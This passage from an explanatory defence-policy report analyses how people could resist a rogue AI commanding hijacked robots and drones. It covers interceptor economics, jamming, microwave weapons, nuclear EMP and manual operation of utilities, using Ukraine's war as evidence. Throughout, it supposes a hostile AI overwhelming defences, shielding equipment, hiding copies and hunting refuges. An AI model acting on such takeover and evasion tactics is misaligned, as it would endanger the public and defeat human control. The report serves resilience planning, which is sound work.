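| Jet-powered Shaheds | October | 66% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | 22–28 November | 77% | UA.News |
| Other drones, including decoys | 22–28 November | 91% | UA.News |
| Ballistic missiles | the year so far | 10.2% | CSIS |

Shooting down 77% of drones instead of 91% means that 23 in every hundred get through instead of nine, more than twice as many. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet-powered drones in one week, compared with about 70 of the other kinds.

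The drone figures come from Ukraine's armed forces, which have reasons to report success. But a drone that gets past the defences may still miss. *Better Late Than Never* (2026), from FPRI, another American think tank, estimated in March that fewer than 10% of Shaheds hit their targets, but that was before Russia used jet-powered drones heavily.

### Cheap interceptors

Much of Ukraine's success comes from interceptors, small drones that destroy other drones. On average, they cost up to about $3,000 each, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). A missile for the American Patriot system costs more than $3 million. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends roughly $350,000 on Shaheds for every target it hits. If one in ten hits, that is about $35,000 per drone, so Ukraine could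 use several interceptors on each Shahed and still spend less than Russia.

This comparison would be much worse for defenders if the attacker had hijacked the robots instead of buying them. The defenders would still have to pay for their interceptors, and each robot they destroyed would be a loss to its owner.

Ukraine can also make interceptors quickly. Just Security reports that by early 2026 Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 a day, and that interceptors accounted for 70% of the Shaheds stopped in the Kyiv region in February. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) puts Russia's production capacity at 404 Shaheds a day, with a goal of 1,000 by the end of the year.

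Russia responded to the interceptors with faster drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, found that Russia's launches of jet-powered drones rose from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and that Ukraine then stopped a smaller share of all drones. Soldiers told the BBC that some of the new Shaheds are too fast for Ukraine's interceptors, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). Someone who hijacked delivery drones would find it harder to adapt this way, because a software update can change a drone's route but not its engine.

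Defenders can also simply run out of interceptors. If they have *I* of them, each with a chance *q* of stopping a drone, and *N* drones arrive at once, where *N* is at least as large as *I*, the number that get through is

$$L = N - qI$$

Suppose a city has 500 interceptors and each works 80% of the time. If 500 drones attack, 100 get through, but if 1,000 attack, 600 get through because the defenders run out of interceptors. Russia launched more than 800 drones in one night in September 2025, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Air Defenses*. The 10,000 robots left running after a shutdown that stops 99.9% of robots would be about twelve times as many, although most might not be able to fly or fight.

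Coordinated drones could exhaust the defences deliberately. Stacie Pettyjohn, who studies drone warfare at the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that some drones in a swarm might draw the defenders' fire to open a gap for the others.

Other cheap defences include the truck-mounted machine guns that Ukraine uses. In Breaking Defense (2026), Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends helicopters and propeller aircraft with guns as an affordable way to stop many drones while "accepting that there will always be more." Combining several methods makes up for the weaknesses of each. If three layers each stop 60% of the drones that reach them, and their failures are independent, only 6.4% get past all three.

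Ukraine increasingly uses machines to fight machines on the ground as well. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports a brigade's claim that its ground robot shot down a jet-powered drone on 23 November. Defensive robots are a sensible answer to being outnumbered, but they add more armed machines that somebody could hijack. A city storing 10,000 interceptors would have to keep them disconnected and make sure they shared no software with the robots they might have to fight.

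Most cities have nothing like Ukraine's defences. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) examines only American operations overseas, partly because several agencies share responsibility for stopping drones within the United States and various rules restrict how they can do it. Police in Los Angeles might have to work out who is allowed to shoot at a drone while it is approaching the port.

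Owners could protect some buildings without shooting at the machines. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend shelters, armour, camouflage and dispersal alongside active defences. Nets and cages have stopped some explosive drones in Ukraine, but they give less protection against bombs dropped by drones. At a port, barriers could stop trucks. Wider spacing between storage tanks would make it harder for one fire to spread, but moving hundreds of existing tanks would be difficult.

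### Jamming, cables and onboard guidance

A jammer drowns out the radio signal between a drone and its pilot, so the drone flies home or falls. Other jammers interfere with satellite navigation and send the drone off course. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider jamming one of the most effective ways to stop commercial drones, which would probably make up much of a hijacked fleet. But jamming navigation around a port would also affect ships and ambulances.

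Armies have found several ways around jamming. Some drones use radios that switch rapidly between frequencies. Others unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, so they need no radio link. These fibre-optic drones can strike targets over 30 kilometres away, according to the Atlantic Council, and helped Russia force Ukrainian troops out of its Kursk region by March 2025. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables as long as 50 kilometres.

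The cables on fibre-optic drones can catch on trees, and Ukraine has struggled to produce the drones in large numbers and to a consistent standard. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a soldier described a dangerous trip to swap faulty drones for working ones. A hijacker also couldn't attach cables to thousands of other people's drones.

Onboard guidance is more relevant to a robot uprising. A drone that can recognise an oil tank with its camera and steer itself over the last few kilometres doesn't need a pilot's signal. A robot with AGI on board could also choose new targets by itself. Jamming could still stop such robots from coordinating by radio, and under Lanchester's law a divided force is much weaker. Camouflage might also confuse their cameras.

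A company can sometimes cut a link that is hard to jam. In January 2026, Russian forces began fitting large numbers of drones with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. This gave the drones more range and let them threaten Ukrainian supply lines far behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. SpaceX can restrict the service by area, and Ukraine's President Zelenskyy told the BBC that the company was technically the one that restricted it in occupied parts of Ukraine. But, like an internet shutdown, this would not stop a drone that could operate without a connection.

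### Microwave weapons

High-power microwaves disable a machine's electronics, so they can work on drones that jamming doesn't stop. They can also hit many drones at once, whereas a laser has to stay on one target until it burns through.

On 26 August 2025, the American company Epirus demonstrated a microwave weapon called Leonidas at a military camp in Indiana. According to Epirus (2025), the weapon disabled all 61 drones that flew against it in five scenarios, including 49 with a single pulse. Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025) describes the targets as small quadcopters similar to commercial ones, so the result is fairly relevant to hijacked civilian drones.

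The result of 61 out of 61 is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because one pulse brought down 49 of the drones, so their results weren't independent. Sixty-one independent successes would give 95% confidence that the weapon stops at least 95% of such drones. If the five scenarios count as five tests, the same calculation supports a success rate of only about 55% or higher. Epirus also sells the weapon and was reporting on its own demonstration, although military observers attended. Pettyjohn and Campbell warn more generally that American testing often creates false confidence, because the imitation enemy drones and the trials of electromagnetic weapons are unrealistic.

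Range is a bigger limitation, because microwave weapons reach only a few kilometres. A weapon with a range of 2 kilometres covers about 12.6 square kilometres, so a large port would need several. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cross those 2 kilometres in 72 seconds, leaving little time to try another defence if the weapon failed.

The US Army has a $43.6 million contract with Epirus that includes two newer microwave systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus' Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst*. Each system costs at most $22 million, since the contract may cover other work. At this price, governments could protect some ports and power stations, but not every town. Microwaves can also damage friendly electronics, which is a serious problem near a hospital.

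The trial didn't test robots on the ground. A quadcopter falls when its electronics fail, but a truck carrying explosives could keep rolling towards a tank. The truck's metal body might also shield some of its electronics. A humanoid would probably fall over, but people couldn't immediately tell whether it was permanently disabled.

### Cutting off energy, repairs and factories

People could also attack what the robots need to keep operating. This avoids a battle against greater numbers, but it mainly helps in a long conflict.

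A general blackout would do people much more harm than its effect on the robots might justify. Ten million robots using an average of 500 watts each would need 5 gigawatts, or roughly 1% of the electricity Americans use. Shutting down the grid to deny them that power would also stop water pumps, refrigerators and heating. Hospital generators would need more fuel within days.

Disconnecting only the charging stations would do far less harm, provided that the robots couldn't plug into ordinary sockets. RAND has proposed that robots update their software only at authorised charging stations. If regulators also made those stations the only places where robots can charge, officials could switch off a few thousand known sites. Fuel is harder to cut off selectively, because hijacked diesel trucks use the same petrol stations as ambulances and food lorries.

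Waiting wouldn't necessarily favour people. A robot can switch itself off and wait for months, while people need water within days. Robots could also attack people's supplies, as Russian drones do in Ukraine.

Cutting off spare parts and new machines takes longer, but could decide a war that lasted months. Suppose that 10,000 robots are fighting and 5% break down or fall each day. If factories replace all 500 daily losses, there will always be 10,000. If nobody replaces them, only about 460 will be left after 60 days:

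$$10{,}000 \times 0.95^{60} \approx 460$$

Factories are easier to find than robots and much harder to move. But attacking robot production could also harm people, because robot factories share suppliers with makers of cars, medical equipment and the machines people would need for their own defence. Destroying a factory that makes electric motors, for example, could leave people without new water pumps.

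The war in Ukraine suggests that trade restrictions alone work slowly at best. Russian-built Shaheds depend on Western electronics and Chinese components, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, yet Russia has expanded production. Harasym and colleagues report that drone assembly buildings have gone up rapidly at Alabuga, in central Russia, while parts and raw materials have arrived from China. Fewer countries might be willing to supply a rogue AI, but it could order parts through companies that didn't know who the customer was.

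In his RAND study of last resorts, Vermeer left out microwave attacks and strikes on power and computing sites because he thought they would be difficult to carry out on a global scale. He kept other options, including electromagnetic pulse.

### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power lines far below without the blast reaching the ground. Vermeer focuses on the fastest part of the pulse, which is the most dangerous to electronics. This part peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna.

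Longer wires pick up more of an electromagnetic pulse. A robot's wires are short, while a power grid's can run for hundreds of kilometres, so a pulse used against robots might damage the grid that hospitals depend on more reliably than it damages the robots.

One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is weak over most of that area. Vermeer estimates that it exceeds 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States with a field this strong would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

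$$\frac{0.10 \times 150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150$$

explosions. They couldn't all happen at once, because each one disturbs the air that produces the next pulse, and nobody knows how long the air would take to recover. A rogue AI could use these gaps to move or shield its equipment.

Buildings would weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows, like many data centres and warehouses, would cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. The same one-centimetre antenna would then pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Robots in such a warehouse might survive a pulse that destroyed equipment outside.

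Vermeer argues that this option would be viable only if four assumptions all held.

1. The pulse would damage enough of the electronics that the AI needs. Shielding, wiring and built-in protection vary so much that nobody can know this without setting off a real pulse.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and missiles. This is plausible if the targets are one country's data centres, but much less so if they are robots scattered across the world.
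3. The pulse would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If shielded robots or backup copies of the AI survived, people would have destroyed their own power, computers and communications for very little.
4. Other countries wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. They would see American nuclear missiles launching and then lose their own infrastructure, which would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

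The first assumption is especially doubtful for robots. In 1962, an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, but modern microchips didn't exist then. Engineers can test individual robots in a laboratory, but they can't easily reproduce how such an explosion would affect millions of robots in different buildings.

The fourth assumption might be the hardest to satisfy. An American president could warn other governments first, but they might not believe the warning, and they would have only minutes to decide once the missiles were in the air. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide pulse. He suggests that officials who know which data centres or region the AI depends on might cut the power there instead.

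## Keeping essential services running without trusted machines

Cutting a region's power is a safer way to stop a data centre than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but residents lose power too. People might then have to manage without robots and networks for weeks, because officials had switched them off or nobody could tell which were safe.

This is why officials asked for backup systems in the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA began asking infrastructure operators to prepare something similar through its CI Fortify programme. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should assume that the internet, telephones and suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers may have some access to their control networks. They should plan to work safely in isolation for weeks to months.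 CISA had foreign hackers in mind, but these assumptions fit a rogue AI fairly well.

### What the backups are and how long they last

The times in this table are rough, and they depend heavily on local preparation.

| Service | Backup | How long it might last | What runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | shortwave radio, satellite phones, messengers | a day or two per battery, longer with solar panels | trained operators |
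| Power | local generators, then a restarted grid | days on stored fuel | fuel, or large transformers |
| Water | storage tanks, then manual pumping | days from tanks, weeks with deliveries | staff, fuel and chemicals |
| Food | stocks in homes, shops and national reserves | days in shops, months in some reserves | transport |
| Medicine | hospital and national stocks | days to months | refrigeration and imports |
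| Payments | cash, offline cards, vouchers | days to weeks | banknotes and trust |

Shortwave radio signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so they can cross a country without masts, cables or satellites. Knowing who is speaking is harder, because an AI could imitate a minister's voice. Operators could ask for code words from a printed list, provided nobody had kept a copy on a networked computer.

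Restarting a dead power grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. Some, including many hydroelectric dams, can start on their own. Engineers use these to power up a line to a larger station, then reconnect customers in small blocks, since too much demand at once would shut the generators down again. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, Spain restored nearly all its supply by the next morning. But it could draw electricity from France and Morocco, and its engineers could trust their control systems. Replacing large transformers damaged by an electromagnetic pulse could take years.

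Local stocks would give people time to restart the grid. Switzerland makes companies hold reserves of some medicines and of staple foods, mostly enough food for three or four months. Several European governments suggest keeping about €70 to €100 in cash per person, enough for roughly three days. Shops would also need staff who can sell food without a working till.

These services depend on one another. A single dialysis session uses more than 100 litres of clean water, so a hospital with a working generator would still have to stop dialysis if its water supply failed.

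### How a water utility could go manual

A hypothetical town of 50,000 people uses 20 million litres of water a day. Ten operators supervise its automated pumps and treatment works. One morning, the tank levels on their screens stop matching the gauges on the tanks.

1. The operators disconnect the control system from the office network, the internet and their suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says that organisations have to build these isolation points beforehand, because vital systems can't share any infrastructure with the rest if they are to be physically isolated.
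2. Crews drive to each pumping station and switch the pumps to manual. This works only if the switch controls the motor directly. If it sends its signal through the same computer, the attacker may still be in charge.
3. Managers decide who gets water. They keep the hospital supplied and ration everyone else, which brings use down to 2.5 million litres a day. But the pipes leak another 3 million, so full tanks holding 20 million litres would last less than four days without pumping. Closing off the leakiest districts would help.
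4. Operators add chlorine by hand and test the water with portable kits. At 2 milligrams per litre, 5.5 million litres need 11 kilograms a day. A stock that normally lasts a month would last more than three, though liquid chlorine products weaken in storage.
5. If the grid is down, generators run the pumps. At half a kilowatt-hour per thousand litres, they would burn nearly 800 litres of diesel a day, so a 5,000-litre tank would last about six days.

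Staff are the next problem. Suppose the utility needs two people at the treatment works and two pairs driving between pumps and tanks, day and night. At 40 hours a week each, it needs

$$\frac{6 \times 168}{40} \approx 25$$

operators, even before anyone falls ill. The ten it has couldn't cover these shifts even if they each worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Firefighters or retired plumbers could read gauges, but calculating chemical doses and handling chlorine safely take training.

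Manual operation has worked on a smaller scale. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the utility ran the station manually. But that was one station, and its staff could still use telephones and buy fuel.

The utility also has to restore its automatic system. It can rebuild the controllers from offline backups, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* warns that recovery may depend on licensing servers or business networks. Software that must check its licence over the internet could fail to start in the emergency the backup was meant for.

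### Keeping people who can do the work

Vermeer and colleagues devote only one sentence to warning about a shortage of trained repair workers and propose no specific remedy, but there is good reason to take the warning seriously.

If a country starts with 100,000 human power-line workers and robots replace the 5% who leave each year, about 36,000 people will remain after 20 years. Training a line worker takes roughly four years, so a government couldn't rebuild the workforce during a crisis.

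The people who remain may also be out of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to deal with rare failures while taking away the daily work that would have prepared them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' physical control held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A water operator might remember how to turn a valve but forget which one to turn. The pilots were still flying regularly, so people who had handed their whole job to robots would probably do worse.

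In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations in Ukraine and cut power to roughly 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the old equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

Several measures could preserve such skills:

- Utilities could run equipment manually on a regular schedule. Crowell & Moring report that CISA recommends exercises and drills, not just written plans. One day a month would take about 5% of working days. It would also reveal valves that have rusted shut, which a simulator wouldn't.
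- Governments could pay retired workers to stay available. This is cheap, but it works for only one generation unless younger people join them.
- Schools could keep teaching older methods. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.
- Regulators could require that a person can reach and operate every essential control. A plant built for robots might otherwise leave out ladders, handwheels or even lights.

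Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also recommends preserving manual operation, but acknowledges that maintaining it alongside automation costs money. That cost would grow as robots improve, because a company that keeps 25 operators would be competing with one that keeps three. Voluntary commitments would probably erode, so the requirement to preserve manual operation would have to be in law or in the utility's contract.

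Practice also guards against the kind of dependence on machines that Gruetzemacher counts as an accidental loss of control. If a town can't pump water without its machines, an off switch is of little use because turning them off would also cut the water supply.

### Food after a long loss of electricity and industry

Stocks and manual skills might carry a country through several weeks. If electricity and industry stayed down for years, farmers would run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and harvests would shrink.

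*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) uses a statistical model to estimate how much yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall after a worldwide loss of infrastructure. In the first year, with farmers rationing their remaining supplies, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the supplies ran out, yields would fall by 35% to 48%. Some heavily industrialised farming regions would lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

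These losses are severe, but they may not have to mean worldwide famine. Cassidy and colleagues (2013), in *Redefining Agricultural Yields*, estimated that people directly eat only 55% of the calories in the world's crops. Animals eat 36%, and about 12% of those calories come back as meat, milk and eggs. The rest mostly becomes biofuel. People therefore get about

$$0.55 + 0.36 \times 0.12 \approx 0.59$$

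of all crop calories. If every harvest fell by 48% and people ate everything that was left, they would have 0.52, or about 88% of what they get today. Wasting less food could cover much of the difference. Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, reached a similarly hopeful conclusion, relying on less animal feed, less biofuel, less waste and more planted land.

The difficulty is moving the food. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn et al., 2025) modelled trade in the same four crops, which supply about 60% of the calories people eat. In the model, most countries lost 25% to 50% of their imports after a worldwide loss of infrastructure. Those losses come from smaller harvests, so export bans or ships without fuel would make them worse. A city could starve while grain rotted a few hundred kilometres away. None of these studies considers that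 hostile robots could also attack the trucks.

Gruetzemacher says food is probably the easiest place to start because the research already exists, but that no state has acted on it. That may slightly understate what countries with large reserves, such as Switzerland, have done, but a four-month reserve is meant to last until trade recovers. After a worldwide collapse, farmers would also need seed, hand tools and a plan for farming without diesel.

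### Refuges

A refuge protects a small group of people so that humanity can recover if nearly everyone else dies. Karim Jebari's *Existential Risks* (2015) argues for isolated, self-sufficient refuges that people occupy all the time, since a disaster might give no warning. Turchin and Green's *Aquatic Refuges for Surviving a Global Catastrophe* (2017) suggests converting nuclear submarines into refuges, since they can already stay underwater for months. Nick Beckstead's *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), however, argues that purpose-built refuges would make a difference in few scenarios, partly because bunkers, submarines and remote communities already exist.

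Another objection is that a hostile AI, unlike a volcano or an asteroid, can look for the refuge. Even a hidden refuge leaves traces, such as building contracts, food deliveries and employees who stop using their phones. It also has to get rid of heat, including about 10 kilowatts from the bodies of every hundred people inside, which an infrared camera might detect at an air vent.

Building more refuges helps only if finding one doesn't reveal the others. Suppose there are ten, and an AI has an independent 20% chance of finding each one in any year. After ten years, each has about an 11% chance of remaining hidden, and there is a 68% chance that at least one does. But if a ministry keeps all ten addresses in one file, an AI that reads the file can find them all. Secrecy also makes democratic oversight hard, since taxpayers would be funding something nobody could inspect.

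Refuges could still be useful because they need to stay hidden only until the robots break down, which might take months if the robots depend on people for spare parts. But refuges would do almost nothing for the other eight billion people, and most robot attacks would fall far short of causing extinction. For an attack lasting a few days, ordinary basements with water and a radio would protect many more people for the same money.

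### Paying for backups now

The main argument for paying for backups now is that they also help in more likely emergencies. CISA says its measures can improve resilience to natural disasters, communications outages and routine failures, according to ExecutiveGov. Jackson calls many such measures "dual-use protections". He says most work even when no one knows who caused the incident, which would have helped the officials in RAND's exercise.

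Here is an invented example for one region. The probabilities and damages are illustrative, although the solar storm figure is within the range of published estimates for a storm as strong as the one in 1859.

| Threat | Chance per year | Damage without backups | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by people | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Severe solar storm | 0.5% | $2 billion | $10 million |
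| War | 0.2% | $3 billion | $6 million |
| Robot attack | 0.01% | $5 billion | $0.5 million |

If backups prevent 30% of the damage, they save about $8 million a year on average. A programme costing $5 million a year is therefore worth funding, even for someone who thinks a robot attack is impossible. If robots were the only threat, the same programme would save $150,000 a year.

Even so, companies may not pay for it themselves. Jackson cites research done after the 11 September 2001 attacks, which found that businesses may hesitate to protect themselves if they expect others not to. A water utility that buys generators still fails if its fuel supplier can't pump diesel without the internet. Governments could require everyone to have the basic backups, or pay for those that mostly benefit the public.

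Manual controls, food reserves and drills are easy to justify because they would also help in other disasters, such as a solar storm. A hidden refuge mostly can't be justified this way, because hiding helps only against a threat that searches for people.

Backups designed for ordinary disasters may also rest on the wrong assumptions. After a hurricane, utilities borrow repair crews from places the storm missed, and nobody attacks the crews. In a robot attack, neighbouring regions might need their own crews, and the attacker could target the generators first. A utility that wants its storm plan to cover robot attacks should check how long it could manage with only its own staff and the fuel on site.
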